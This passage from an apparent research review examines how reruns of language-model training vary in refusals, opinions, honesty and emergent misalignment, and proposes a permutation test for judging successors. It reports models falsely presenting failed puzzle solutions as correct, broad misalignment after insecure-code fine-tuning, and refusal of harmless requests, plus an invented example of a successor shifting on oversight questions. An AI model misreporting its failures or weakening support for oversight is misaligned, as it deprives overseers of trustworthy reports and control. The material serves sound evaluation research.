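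Any two models agree to some extent, because they all refuse the most blatant requests and comply with the ones hardest to refuse. The researchers could estimate and subtract this shared part on 1,212 of the prompts. After the subtraction, the gap in correlation between pairs from the same run and pairs from different runs grew from 0.210 to 0.525. A list of value questions probably has the same problem, since questions that every model answers alike make any two runs look similar.

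The remaining differences are distinctive enough to identify a run. Matching each model to the one with the most similar refusals found its partner from the same run in all 75 cases, and 50 random prompts were enough 98 per cent of the time. Matching an unfamiliar model to its data recipe worked for only 24 of 50 models.

The weakest part of the experiment is the classifier, WildGuard, which misses many refusals. By its labels, the models failed to refuse 52.8 per cent of the time, but a check of those labels lowered the figure to 27.8 per cent. A classifier that makes the same mistake on two nearly identical responses also makes models from the same run look too similar. Two of the researchers therefore labelled 1,200 responses by hand without knowing which model had written them. Pairs of models from the same run had a correlation 0.156 higher than pairs from different runs by the hand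 labels, and 0.203 higher by WildGuard's labels of the same responses. The effect remains, but the hand-labelled responses came from only four models, and the 95 per cent interval for the difference runs from 0.036 to 0.294.

### How often a model refuses

The overall refusal rate depends much more on the data recipe. Chang and colleagues attribute 49 per cent of the variation in it to the recipe, 32 per cent to the pre-training run and 19 per cent to the post-training seed. These shares are rough, and the interval for the recipe's share runs from 12 to 70 per cent. The two results are compatible because a data recipe can make a model more cautious in general without determining which borderline requests it answers.

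Even so, a single model is a poor guide to its recipe's average rate of non-refusal. When the researchers compared one model from each of two recipes, the model with the higher rate came from the recipe with the lower six-model average 23.4 per cent of the time. A single model's rate typically differs from its recipe's average by 3.4 percentage points, about as much as the averages vary between recipes (a standard deviation of 3.5 points). Using three pre-training runs per recipe reduces the typical error to 2.0 points.

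If a successor refuses 3 percentage points more often than its predecessor, and each model was trained only once, the developer can't tell whether the new training recipe caused the change. A 15-point rise would be stronger evidence that it did.

### Refusals after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning costs far less than pre-training, so more researchers have repeated it. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on two ordinary sets of instructions with the safety-related questions removed. They used five random seeds for each combination of model and instruction set, then tested the models on 440 unsafe instructions. In the most extreme case, a Llama model fulfilled 73% of the unsafe instructions with one seed and 82% with another.

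The seed probably didn't cause all of that nine-point range. The wide ranges appeared when the models answered at a temperature of 0.7, which lets chance affect their choice of words (at 0, a model always takes the likeliest word). By the usual formula, asking an unchanged model 440 questions once each would give a standard error of up to 2 points at this level, so five such measurements would typically span up to 4.6 points. Nine points is also the widest range found across several settings and five stages of training. Fine-tuning raised harmfulness substantially in every case, so the direction of the change was more dependable than its size.

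*The Instability of Safety* (2025) measures this sampling noise without retraining the models. It reports that, on average, 19.4 per cent of refusal decisions flip between attempts at a temperature of 1, and 7.8 per cent still flip at a temperature of 0. Single answers are therefore a poor basis for comparing two models.

Two later papers found smaller differences between seeds. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports results from three seeds for models trained on one task after another. After training, Mistral-7B fulfilled 75.3 per cent of harmful requests, with a standard deviation of 1.3 points, and a Llama model fulfilled 41.0 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) compares two seeds for three ways of training Qwen3-8B. The largest gap between seeds was 2.3 points for unsafe answers to harmful requests, 4.1 points for refusing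 political questions and 8.0 points for refusing harmless requests. Each of these is the largest of about 35 comparisons, so a typical gap would be smaller.

Refusals of harmless requests may vary most between retrained models because safety training contains many clearly harmful requests and fewer that only sound harmful, so it determines responses to the second kind less firmly. A company that tracks only refusals of dangerous requests could miss that a successor has become noticeably more reluctant to answer ordinary ones.

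### Admitting failure

Reruns differ far more in honesty, at least in one well-studied case. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (Feng, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) used an arithmetic puzzle in which a model must combine four numbers to reach a target. A program can check the answer, so failures are unambiguous. Most of the experiments started with a model that had already learned from examples to report its failures. The researchers then applied reinforcement learning that rewarded correct solutions and did not take the reports into account. The disclosure rate is the share of failed attempts in which the model's answer acknowledges the failure.

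| Model | Training runs | Puzzles solved | Failures disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 20 | 34–49% | 26–90% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 20 | 38–49% | 7–90% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 8 | 30–62% | 6–63% |

The standard deviation of the disclosure rate is 3.9 times that of the share of puzzles solved in the first row and 7.5 times in the second. The 32-billion-weight model had not previously been trained to report failures, so the researchers asked for reports in the prompt. Disclosure rates also covered nearly the whole range in 20 runs on a different task, finding the shortest path through a network.

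When an answer didn't disclose a failure, it either ended without comment or presented the wrong solution as correct. False claims of success made up 9 to 28 per cent of failures across the 20 small Qwen runs, and 2 to 59 per cent across 19 runs of a 7-billion-weight version. A company that released the run with the lowest rate could therefore repeat the recipe exactly and get the run with the highest.

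Reinforcement learning had no consistent effect on disclosure. In the small Qwen models, average disclosure was 67.7 per cent before the training and 62.8 per cent after it, with ten runs above the starting point and ten below. The averages alone would suggest that the training had little effect on honesty.

These runs don't all perform similarly enough to belong to one Rashomon set. The share of puzzles solved spans 15 points in the small Qwen models, so with a tolerance of one point, many of the 20 would fall outside a set drawn around one of the better runs. The share spans 32 points for the 32-billion-weight model, and Feng and colleagues treat the results for the two larger models as less conclusive because of this variation in skill. Honesty still varied much more than skill, but the experiment doesn't show exactly how much disclosure would vary within a strict tolerance.

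#### Why the runs diverge

Feng and colleagues traced the differences to causes as small as rounding errors. They trained six models with the same seed and data order, changing only how the software divided each batch of examples to fit the processor's memory. The division makes no mathematical difference, but it changes how rounding errors add up. Disclosure ranged from 19 to 85 per cent across the six models. When they repeated a run with an identical setup, they got exactly the same model all five times.

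The researchers also stopped training halfway, made copies of the model, and continued each copy with different random choices. They ran eight such tests. In the one with the widest spread, ten continuations ended with disclosure rates from 11 to 88 per cent. Rates typically varied much less, with a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from answers it has just produced, so a small difference in one answer changes what it learns next and can grow.

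Another experiment supports the idea that behaviour varies when training doesn't specify it. The researchers trained models on examples that sometimes began with "Thanks for the question", with no indication of when to use the phrase. After reinforcement learning, its frequency ranged from 0 to 90 per cent across runs. They then added markers to the prompts, one for using the phrase and another for omitting it. All 20 runs followed this rule perfectly halfway through training, and 19 still did at the end. The phrase has no moral content, so the variation isn't limited to honesty.

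A developer can reduce the spread in disclosure without deciding exactly what every report should contain. Feng and colleagues added a penalty for drifting from the model's starting behaviour on failed attempts. In the small Qwen models, the standard deviation of disclosure fell from 18.9 to 8.9 points. Some of this drop came from slower learning, since unpenalised models of similar skill had a standard deviation of 13.9. In the models with 7 billion weights, the standard deviation fell from 28 to 9 points over 19 matched pairs of runs. The small models lost some skill with the penalty, while the larger ones solved slightly more puzzles.

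Smaller experiments with Google's Gemma and Microsoft's Phi models did not show the same wide spread in disclosure, and a different reinforcement-learning algorithm produced a narrower spread. This kind of training can produce large variation in disclosure, but nobody knows how common that is in commercial models, which work on far more varied tasks.

### Opinions

*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* comes closest to the everyday meaning of "values". Its main experiments use American survey questions on which two groups give different majority answers, and the test across seeds uses those that divide Democrats from Republicans. The researchers trained three models of 7 to 8 billion weights on the two parties' answers, mixed in eleven proportions from all Republican to all Democratic. They measured the result with an agreement score:

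agreement = (answers matching Democrats) / (answers matching Democrats + answers matching Republicans)

A score of 0 means the model always sides with Republicans, and 1 means it always sides with Democrats. The researchers repeated the training with three seeds, calculated the standard deviation for each mixture, and combined the eleven standard deviations into one figure by taking the square root of their average square. They did this for five kinds of post-training, all of which began by training the model to copy example answers. Some then added preference training (in which a model learns to favour one answer over another), reinforcement learning, or both.

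| Post-training after the example answers | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | OLMo-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.042 | 0.033 | 0.023 |
| Preference training | 0.023 | 0.023 | 0.012 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.025 | 0.064 | 0.064 |
| Preference training, then reinforcement learning | 0.036 | 0.033 | 0.037 |
| Reinforcement learning, then preference training | 0.056 | 0.018 | 0.076 |

The standard deviation between seeds ranges from 0.012 to 0.076. At 0.076, two runs of the same recipe would typically differ by about 0.11 (the standard deviation times the square root of 2). Changing the data has a far larger effect. For a Llama model trained on example answers alone, raising the Democratic share of the answers from 40 to 60 per cent moved the agreement score from 0.26 to 0.72. Even a modest change in the balance of opinions in a developer's training data will be clearly distinguishable from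 the differences between seeds.

These spreads probably understate how much retrained models differ on value questions in general. The researchers measured them on questions that training had covered in different wording, which leaves less room for variation. All three seeds also started from the same pre-trained model, so the figures exclude any differences that a new pre-training run would cause.

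Opposing changes cancel out in the score, as they do in a topic average, so two runs with equal scores can still side with different parties on many questions. Similarly, the refusal totals in Chang and colleagues' study didn't show differences between individual cases.

Changing the format of a question had a larger effect than changing the seed. The researchers asked three ordinary assistant models the questions in five formats. When they reversed the order of the options, the models' answers differed from those they gave in another format about half the time. A developer should ask the predecessor and successor the same questions in the same formats, preferably several, because otherwise a new sensitivity to option order may look like a new opinion.

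### Equal scores with different training behind them

Two models can also match on a test and then react differently to later training or pressure. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* took Llama models through three stages of post-training, recorded which party each one favoured after the first and last stages, and then trained them further on the other party's answers. Among the models that favoured Democrats after the last stage, this further training flipped 28 per cent of the Democratic answers if the models had also favoured Democrats after the first stage, and 83 per cent if they had favoured Republicans then.

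When the prompt told the model to pick the other party's answer, the effect depended mainly on the first stage. Across the three model families, 5 to 17 per cent of answers flipped if the first stage had given the model a clear leaning, and 33 to 38 per cent if it had not. The models were deliberately trained on different data, so the result is about different training recipes and is weak evidence of how much models differ when only the seed changes.

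Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, found something similar for refusals. They took one partly trained model of 1 billion weights and continued its pre-training in six ways, each with 500 million tokens of a different kind of text, about 1 per cent of what the model had already been trained on. They then trained all six versions on the same example conversations, after which the versions were within about a point of one another on refusals, following instructions and general ability. After identical preference training aimed at helpfulness, the refusal rate fell by 32.2 points in the version whose last pre-training text was ordinary web pages, and by 24.0 points in the version that had finished on text about safety.

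Reinforcement learning on an arithmetic task produced the same pattern, with losses of 16.9 and 6.1 points. Both versions learned the arithmetic equally well. Placing the safety text before a block of web text, instead of last, removed most of the protection. But the version that kept more of its refusals also refused more harmless requests, so it hadn't become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

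The experiment weakens the case for treating two models as interchangeable because they pass the same tests, even if those tests include refusals. It also suggests that the plan to branch a frontier model shortly before the end of pre-training may produce branches that differ little. Lu and colleagues gave their branches different kinds of text, so a developer who only reorders the remaining text should expect smaller differences. The difference between the two versions also shrank with the last portion's share of the whole, from 9.1 points at 1 per cent to 3.0 at 0.1 per cent and 0.5 at about 0.01 per cent.

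### Misalignment after narrow training

In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that training OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code made it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect now known as emergent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein (*Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, 2026) reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, then repeated the experiment on 12 open models, the largest with 671 billion weights. They trained one copy of each open model on insecure code and another on secure code, then repeated both with a second random seed.

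They tested the copies with 240 unfinished sentences that didn't invite a harmful ending, and collected three completions of each. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored every completion from 0 to 10, where 10 means fully aligned. The effect size is how many points lower the insecure-code copy scored than the secure-code copy. Five models showed a statistically significant effect with at least one seed.

| Model | Weights | First seed | Second seed |
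|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |

Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B showed a significant effect with both seeds. Someone who had fine-tuned Llama-3.1-70B once might have concluded that it was immune or vulnerable, depending on the seed. But classifying results as significant or not exaggerates the difference. Llama's effect of 0.99 with the first seed was not significant, while Qwen3-235B's 1.02 was. Effect sizes are more informative, and for three of the five models they differed between seeds by about a point.

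The seeds differed partly in when misalignment appeared. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies during training and found that the models usually learned to write insecure code before they became misaligned more broadly. Qwen3-235B showed no significant misalignment up to step 24 of 40 with one seed, but only up to step 12 with the other. Stopping both runs at step 20 would have produced one model with significant misalignment and one without.

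Not every variation in training changes the outcome. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, fine-tuned a 32-billion-weight Qwen model on risky financial advice and varied the learning schedule, which controls how large each training adjustment is. They found no run that had learned the advice at least as well as another and was meaningfully better aligned on other topics. The apparent gaps between runs shrank as they collected more answers. In this case the training data seem to have pushed every run in the same direction, and the remaining differences came largely from collecting too few answers.

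### Which behaviours move most, and at which stage

The table puts the spreads between runs on one scale, in percentage points. The misalignment scores are missing because they aren't percentages.

| Behaviour | Model size | Runs per recipe | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests not refused (Chang and colleagues) | 1 billion | 6 | 3.4 |
| Harmful requests fulfilled (*Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*) | Mistral-7B and a Llama model | 3 | 0.5–2.5 |
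| Agreement with one party (*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*) | 7–8 billion | 3 | 1.2–7.6 |
| Failures disclosed (Feng and colleagues) | 1.5 billion | 20 | 18.9 |
| Failures disclosed (Feng and colleagues) | 7 billion | 19 | 28 |

Retrained models differ far more in whether they disclose failure than in their refusal rates or opinions. The most plausible reason is that their training specified disclosure less closely. In the refusal and opinion studies, the training data contained examples of the behaviour, while the reinforcement learning in Feng and colleagues' experiment rewarded only correct solutions. Other training methods could change the ranking. Rewarding honest reports directly might well make them as stable as refusals, and refusals might become less stable after a long stage of training that didn't cover them.

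Refusals look stable in this table because it shows only totals. The pre-training run strongly influenced which requests the models refused, and a developer comparing individual answers would find differences much larger than 3.4 points.

Several results suggest that reinforcement learning is a large source of variation in overall rates. In Lu and colleagues' experiment, the standard deviation across seeds of the refusal points lost was less than 1 in preference training and about 3 in reinforcement learning. Adding reinforcement learning straight after training on example answers roughly doubled or tripled the spread of opinions in Qwen3-8B and OLMo-2-7B, but reduced it in Llama-3.1-8B. Adding only preference training reduced the spread in all three.

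This makes the near-perfect agreement of 0.984 between models from one pre-training run less reassuring. Chang and colleagues' post-training had no reinforcement learning, and their post-training seed changed only the order of the examples. If a company's post-training includes a long stage of reinforcement learning, two models trained from the same base model may agree much less. None of these studies varied both the pre-training run and the seed for reinforcement learning, so nobody yet knows which would affect the final model more.

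### Small models and few runs

Only Chang and colleagues repeated pre-training, with models of up to 1 billion weights. The larger experiments all started from an existing pre-trained model, and the largest used two seeds.

A small number of runs also gives a poor estimate of spread. If results across runs follow a bell curve, a standard deviation calculated from three runs has a 95 per cent interval from about half the calculated value to about six times it. With 20 runs, the interval narrows to between about 0.8 and 1.5 times the calculated value. The opinion figures are therefore only a rough estimate of the spread for any single recipe, but the disclosure figures are fairly reliable for the models and puzzles tested.

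Evidence on how model size affects these differences is mixed. For one data recipe, Chang and colleagues found that sharing a pre-training run raised the correlation between two models' refusals by 0.204 at 150 million weights, 0.211 at 300 million and 0.171 at 1 billion. This might mean that larger models differ less from run to run, but the sizes are too small and too close together to establish a trend. Feng and colleagues' 7-billion-weight models varied more than their small ones in both disclosure and skill. Schreiber and Goldstein saw consistent misalignment only in models with more than 200 billion weights, so tests on small models would have missed it.

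No company appears to have published the refusals, disclosures or opinions of two complete training runs of a frontier model. Three of the six researchers who ran the disclosure experiments work at Anthropic, but they used open models from other developers.

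## Testing whether a successor lies inside the set

Churn is the share of cases whose prediction changes when one model replaces another. For an old model h_A, a new model h_B and n cases, it is

C(h_A, h_B) = (1/n) Σᵢ 1[h_A(xᵢ) ≠ h_B(xᵢ)]

In *Launch and Iterate* (2016), Cormier, Milani Fard and colleagues studied churn, the changes in predictions between an old model and its successor, because companies keep retraining their models with new data and features. Ideally, every changed prediction would correct a mistake, but in practice many corrections are offset by new mistakes. The researchers call these offsetting changes unnecessary churn. Watson-Daniels and colleagues point out that if the old model is 90 per cent accurate and the new one 91 per cent, churn can be anywhere from 1 to 19 per cent, depending on how many mistakes the two share. When the predictions are answers to value questions,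 someone has to judge whether the changes are welcome.

*Locally Adaptive Label Smoothing for Predictive Churn* (2021) defines churn as disagreement between retrainings of the same model, even when their accuracy is similar. *Large scale distributed neural network training through online distillation* (2018) argues that two versions of a model should differ at least as much as two retrainings of one version. It also reports that training two copies together, so that each learns to match the other's predictions, cut churn by 35 per cent. Training a successor to imitate its predecessor would probably reduce churn too, so a successor could be closer to its predecessor than a retraining of that predecessor would be.

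### Predicting churn from the old model's set

Watson-Daniels and colleagues asked how much a company can learn about the effects of an update when it has only the old model. Their study is from 2024 and used small networks on tables of personal data, so it predates current language models. They begin with two training datasets, the second an updated version of the first. Each has its own baseline model and its own Rashomon set. Their theorem covers any model h′_A from the old set and any model h′_B from the new one:

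E[C_γ(h′_A, h′_B)] ≤ β√(πn)/γ + 2ε

Here n is the number of training examples and ε is the tolerance. β is the stability of the training method, the most that replacing one training example can change the model's score for any case. C_γ is "smooth churn", which counts a correct prediction as partly wrong if its score clears the decision threshold by less than γ. The first term comes from Cormier and colleagues and accounts for the gap between the two baselines. Each ε accounts for the gap between a baseline and another model in its set.

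With 10,000 training examples, a β of 0.0001, a γ of 0.2 and a tolerance of 0.01, the limit is about 11 per cent. If β is 0.001, the limit rises to about 91 per cent, which is too high to be useful, so the theorem helps only when no single example has much influence.

It also assumes that both datasets are independent random samples from the same source, that the update removes no input variables, and that the order of the examples doesn't affect training. A language model developer breaks at least two of these assumptions by changing the mix of text and using a training procedure that depends on order. Stability is also doubtful, because rounding differences alone changed disclosure so much in the experiments by Feng and colleagues.

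A further problem with the theorem as printed is that its definition of smooth churn subtracts one model's average loss from the other's, instead of taking the absolute difference for each case. Two models that each misjudge 10 per cent of people, with no mistakes in common, have a churn of 20 per cent but almost no difference in average loss. The proof depends on this definition, because membership of a Rashomon set limits a model's average loss but not which cases it gets wrong. The theorem therefore seems to limit the gap in average loss, but it does not limit the number of changed predictions. It also gives no limit for value questions, which have no loss.

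Watson-Daniels and colleagues retrained the old model with different random seeds and marked every test case on which the reruns disagreed. They then updated the model and checked how many of the changed predictions were on marked cases. The new model trained on all the data, while the old one had trained on 95 per cent of it for a small update and half of it for a large one. The table gives their results for a standard neural network.

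| Task | Cases the reruns disagreed on | Changed by small update | Share of these marked in advance | Changed by large update | Share of these marked in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income over $50,000 | 4.7% | 2.8% | 73% | 5.8% | 58% |
| Credit default | 5.3% | 2.9% | 85% | 5.0% | 47% |
| Loan approval | 2.1% | 0.7% | 78% | 4.2% | 68% |

(The loan figures can't all come from the same runs, because 68 per cent of 4.2 is more than 2.1.)

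Including a second type of network, the old model's set contained 73 to 91 per cent of the changes after small updates and 44 to 68 per cent after large ones. If changes fell at random, a set covering 5 per cent of cases would contain about 5 per cent of them, so reruns are a good guide to where an update will change predictions. But after a large update, between a third and a half of the changes were on cases where the reruns had all agreed. (More reruns would have marked more cases, so part of this gap comes from the small number of seeds.)

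A successor to a language model is a much larger update than doubling the data from one source, so many of its changes will probably fall on questions that reruns of the predecessor's training all answer the same way. Those changes are the most likely to come from the new training recipe.

### Which runs to compare

Someone who asks whether a successor's values have changed may mean several things, and each needs different runs.

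| What the developer wants to know | Runs needed |
|---|---|
| Did the new recipe change the model's values? | Several runs of the old recipe and several of the new one |
| Is this successor unusual for its own recipe? | The successor and other runs of the new recipe |
| Is this successor further from its predecessor than a rerun would be? | The successor and other runs of the old recipe, each compared with the predecessor |

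*ufakzeka-1* shows why the effect of a recipe is hard to judge from a single old model. Its developer compared the released model with three runs of the next recipe. When a user stated a wrong number, the released model resisted in 16 of 36 tests, and the new runs did so in 21 to 29. On an identity check, the released model failed 38 times and the new runs failed 30, 46 and 59 times, so the new recipe looks better or worse on identity depending on the run. Resistance improved in all three runs, but the released model might have been an unusually poor run of the old recipe. If the two recipes were equivalent, the released model would rank last of the four by chance one time in four.

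The number of runs a developer needs depends on how much they vary. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* uses a standard formula for the number per recipe:

runs ≥ 2 [(1.96 + 1.28) σ / Δ]²

σ is the standard deviation between runs and Δ is the difference the developer wants to detect. The constants give a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and a 90 per cent chance of detecting a real difference. With a σ of 4.4 points, the researchers needed about 11 runs per recipe to detect their largest effect, 6.3 points, and about 40 to detect one of 3.2. They could afford neither. But three runs give only a rough σ, and over its 95 per cent interval (2.3 to 27.7 points) the number needed to detect the 6.3-point effect goes from 3 to about 400.

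Chang and colleagues found a 3.4-point spread in refusal rates. With that spread, detecting a 3-point change would take about 27 runs of each recipe, while detecting a 15-point change would take about two.

Asking more questions does not make up for having too few runs. Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025) showed this in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* by simulating medical imaging studies. They added each method's variance between seeds to a standard test for whether one method beats another. A larger test set reduces the sampling error but not the seed variance. With a standard deviation of 1 point between seeds, researchers needed a difference of more than about 3 points to be confident that one method was better, and a difference of about 1 point was likely to be a false alarm with any number of test cases. The 1-point standard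 deviation comes from studies with small test sets, and Sanchez and colleagues expect less variability on larger ones.

A developer who finds something odd in a successor should compare it with other runs of the new recipe. If, for example, the successor admits its failures 30 per cent of the time and the other runs admit theirs 70 to 85 per cent of the time, training again will probably fix the problem. If the other runs are also near 30 per cent, the developer has to change the recipe.

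The comparison with reruns of the predecessor is the one that tests whether the successor lies inside the set, and it matters most to people who already rely on the old model. A successor can pass this test even if its recipe has shifted the average, as long as the shift is small compared with the ordinary spread between runs.

### Why new post-training seeds may not be enough

The reruns should repeat every training stage that the developer repeated for the successor. If the successor is the same base model with new post-training, repeating the post-training is enough. *Safety for Whom?* compares several ways of fine-tuning one Qwen3-8B model, so varying the fine-tuning seed was the right kind of check, although two seeds are very few.

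If the developer has also repeated the pre-training, copies made from the old base model are too alike to serve as the comparison set. Refusals correlated at 0.984 between models from the same pre-training run and at 0.811 between models from different runs, so an ordinary successor could look like an extreme outlier.

Lu and colleagues provide a real example of how little post-training seeds can capture. They repeated their comparison of branches that finish on web pages or on safety text, using a second model of about 1 billion weights and three post-training seeds per branch. The web branch lost 18.2 points of refusal, with a standard deviation of 1.6 between seeds, and the safety branch lost 10.5 points, with a standard deviation of 2.4. Judged by the web branch's seeds alone, the safety branch is almost five standard deviations away, although the two shared 99 per cent of their pre-training.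 (Branches that differed only at random would probably be closer.)

Researchers without a large budget could practise the whole comparison on public models such as PolyPythias, a collection of base models that van der Wal and colleagues pre-trained many times on the same text, changing only the random seed. The researchers would need to post-train these models before comparing their refusals.

### The test step by step

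The following test applies the logic of permutation tests, a standard statistical method, to the definitions in the earlier sections. Apparently no one has tried it on a deployed language model.

1. Write the value questions, sort them into topics and choose the measure of difference before any model answers.
2. Retrain the predecessor until m reruns meet the capability tolerance and the safety ceiling. The successor must meet the same conditions.
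3. Put every question to the predecessor, the reruns and the successor, with the same formats and the same number of attempts.
4. For each rerun and for the successor, count the questions on which the majority answer differs from the predecessor's.
5. Count the reruns that differ from the predecessor at least as much as the successor does, and call this number k. The p-value is (1 + k)/(m + 1).

The p-value is the chance of a result at least this extreme if the successor were another run of the old recipe. In that case, the successor and each of the m reruns would be equally likely to differ most from the predecessor, so the successor would do so with probability 1/(m + 1). This is the smallest p-value the test can give, and it equals 20 per cent with four reruns, 5 per cent with 19 and 1 per cent with 99.

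Sampling noise in the answers makes real differences harder to detect, but it doesn't bias this test because it affects the successor and the reruns equally. Selection, however, makes the test too lenient, as when a company trains five successors and releases the one closest to the predecessor.

#### A worked example

Suppose a company retrains a predecessor model 19 times and asks each model 200 value questions, 20 on each of ten topics. One topic is oversight, or whether people should be able to check, correct or switch off an AI system. The table shows how many of each model's majority answers differ from the predecessor's. All the figures are invented.

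| Questions | Range across the 19 reruns | Successor |
|---|---|---|
| All 200 | 16–28 | 26 |
| Oversight (20) | 0–2 | 9 |
| Matters of taste (20) | 3–10 | 4 |
| The other eight topics (160) | 9–18 | 13 |

Overall, the reruns differ from the predecessor on 8 to 14 per cent of questions, and the successor differs on 13 per cent. If two reruns changed 26 answers or more, the p-value is 3/20, or 15 per cent, and the successor is inside the range of ordinary reruns.

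On the 20 oversight questions, the successor changed 9 answers, while no rerun changed more than 2. On the other 180 questions, it changed only 17, fewer than many of the reruns did. The total did not show the large change on oversight because small changes on the other topics offset it.

If oversight was the only topic the company had planned to test, the p-value is 1/20, or 5 per cent. But the company has ten topics, and testing each at the 5 per cent level would give at least one false alarm about 40 per cent of the time if the topics were independent. The usual correction is to divide the threshold by ten, so that each topic needs a p-value of at most 0.5 per cent. That takes at least 199 reruns, because 1/(199 + 1) is 0.5 per cent.

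A method that needs fewer reruns is to give each model a single score, its largest difference on any topic, and rank the models by that score. Nineteen reruns are enough for any number of topics, because there is only one comparison. The test is valid even though the company noticed the oversight result only after seeing the data, as long as it chose the list of topics beforehand.

Comparing raw counts can be misleading because answers vary more on some topics than on others. One rerun changed 10 answers about taste, more than the successor's 9 on oversight, so the p-value would be 2/20, or 10 per cent. But 10 changes are not very surprising on taste, where the models change 6 answers on average, with a standard deviation of 2. The company should instead subtract the topic's average from each count and divide by the topic's standard deviation, calculating both from all 20 models so that it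 treats every model alike.

The rerun's score for taste is (10 − 6)/2, or 2. For oversight, suppose seven reruns changed no answers, eight changed one and four changed two. With the successor's 9 included, the average is 1.25 and the standard deviation is 1.9, so the successor scores about 4. If no rerun scores as high on any topic, the p-value is 5 per cent.

The company now has reason to think that rerunning the old recipe would not have produced this change. It still has to read the nine answers to find out whether the successor has become more or less supportive of oversight.

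### How likely the test is to find a real change

With 19 reruns and a 5 per cent threshold, the test detects a change only if the successor differs from the predecessor more than every rerun does. If the distances follow a bell curve and the new recipe adds a fixed amount to them, the test will detect an addition of one standard deviation 23 per cent of the time, two standard deviations 56 per cent, and three 85 per cent. Even unlimited reruns would raise the detection rate at two standard deviations only to about 64 per cent, because the successor is still a single run of its recipe.

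A developer with only four reruns could assume from the start that the reruns' distances from the predecessor follow a bell curve. To be judged outside the set, the successor would then have to be about 2.6 standard deviations further from the predecessor than the average rerun, compared with about 1.8 with 19 reruns. The assumption is risky with so few runs. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* reports scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 from three seeds, and the researchers thought this looked more like an occasional failure than ordinary scatter. A developer who had seen only the two runs near 76 would have expected the next to score about the same.

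### Why "no difference found" does not mean "the same"

A successor can pass this test because the company collected too little evidence to reject it. With four reruns and a 5 per cent threshold, every successor passes, however strange its answers. Passing is also easy when the training recipe produces models that differ widely from one another. If reruns of the predecessor disclose anywhere from 7 to 90 per cent of their failures, almost any disclosure rate for the successor is inside the range.

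To claim that two models are equivalent, a company needs a different kind of test. It first states the largest change it would accept, then shows that the data rule out anything larger, usually by checking that the whole confidence interval for the change lies below that limit.

In the worked example, the successor changed 26 of 200 answers, or 13 per cent. If the questions are a random sample of the ones users might ask, the 95 per cent upper limit for the share of changed answers is about 17 per cent. The company could therefore claim that the successor changes less than 20 per cent of answers, but not less than 15 per cent. Testing more questions would bring the limit closer to the measured share. The company would need a separate limit for oversight, where the successor changed 45 per cent of the answers.

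### An audit of models and their replacements

*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) compared models from OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Mistral with the models that replaced them. Facchini tested the old models in September 2025 and their successors in September 2026. Each model decided whether to invest in a start-up, and how much. The pitch stayed the same while the founder's name and university varied to signal gender, origin and whether the founder had an elite education. Each model answered 5,400 times per pitch.

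Every model gave more money to founders from Harvard, Oxford and Tsinghua, so the successors kept this preference. But when Facchini tested nine effects of gender, origin and university together, the successor differed from its predecessor in all four pairs. For example, the old DeepSeek model funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than others, and its successor funded them 33 points more often. Among funded founders, the extra amount given to elite founders fell from about €30,000 to €9,000.

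Correcting for the number of tests changed several conclusions. In the OpenAI pair, the elite advantage grew by about €12,000, with a p-value of 0.024 before correction for 36 tests and 0.6 after. Only DeepSeek's change in the elite effect remained statistically significant after correction.

Measured in standard deviations, Mistral's elite effect seemed to double, from 0.23 to 0.51, but the gap in euros hardly changed. The successor's investments varied much less, so the same gap equaled more standard deviations. A developer who reports differences in standard deviations should therefore also report them in the original units.

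Only the OpenAI comparison isolates the effect of replacing the model, because Facchini could still query both models on the same day. The other comparisons mix the effect of a new model with that of a year's delay, and a model's answers can change while its name stays the same. The elite effect in OpenAI's gpt-4.1 fell from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations over the year, and the nine effects together changed significantly.

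Facchini also repeated the measurements after five weeks to see how much a model varies without being replaced. gpt-4.1 barely changed, going from 0.37 to 0.38. Its successor, gpt-5.6-sol, went from 0.34 to 0.17, although this change was not statistically significant at the level of founders' names. The two models therefore looked almost identical in September but quite different in October. Facchini treats the change as instability in the new model.

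Each repeat queries a model that the company has already trained, so repeating the queries can't show how much a second training run would have differed. Facchini calculated the p-values across the 36 founder names, so they indicate that the differences would probably appear with other names, but not whether they would appear with another run of the same recipe. An outsider can't test this, because only OpenAI can retrain gpt-4.1. Facchini acknowledges that the audit did not estimate the variance between runs, and describes this part of the work as a check for consistency with a theory developed after collecting the data.

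In the audit, Facchini said that failing to detect a difference is not evidence of stability, and used an equivalence test to check whether gpt-4.1's nine effects had stayed within a stated limit over the year. Five of the nine passed with a limit of 0.2 standard deviations, and none passed with a limit of 0.1.

### A test based on repeated sessions

Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, propose a rule that sounds very close to the test described here. In their paper, an agent is a language model together with its persona, record of past events and standing rules. When a company swaps the model and keeps everything else, the agent passes only if its behaviour changes by no more than the "replication variance".

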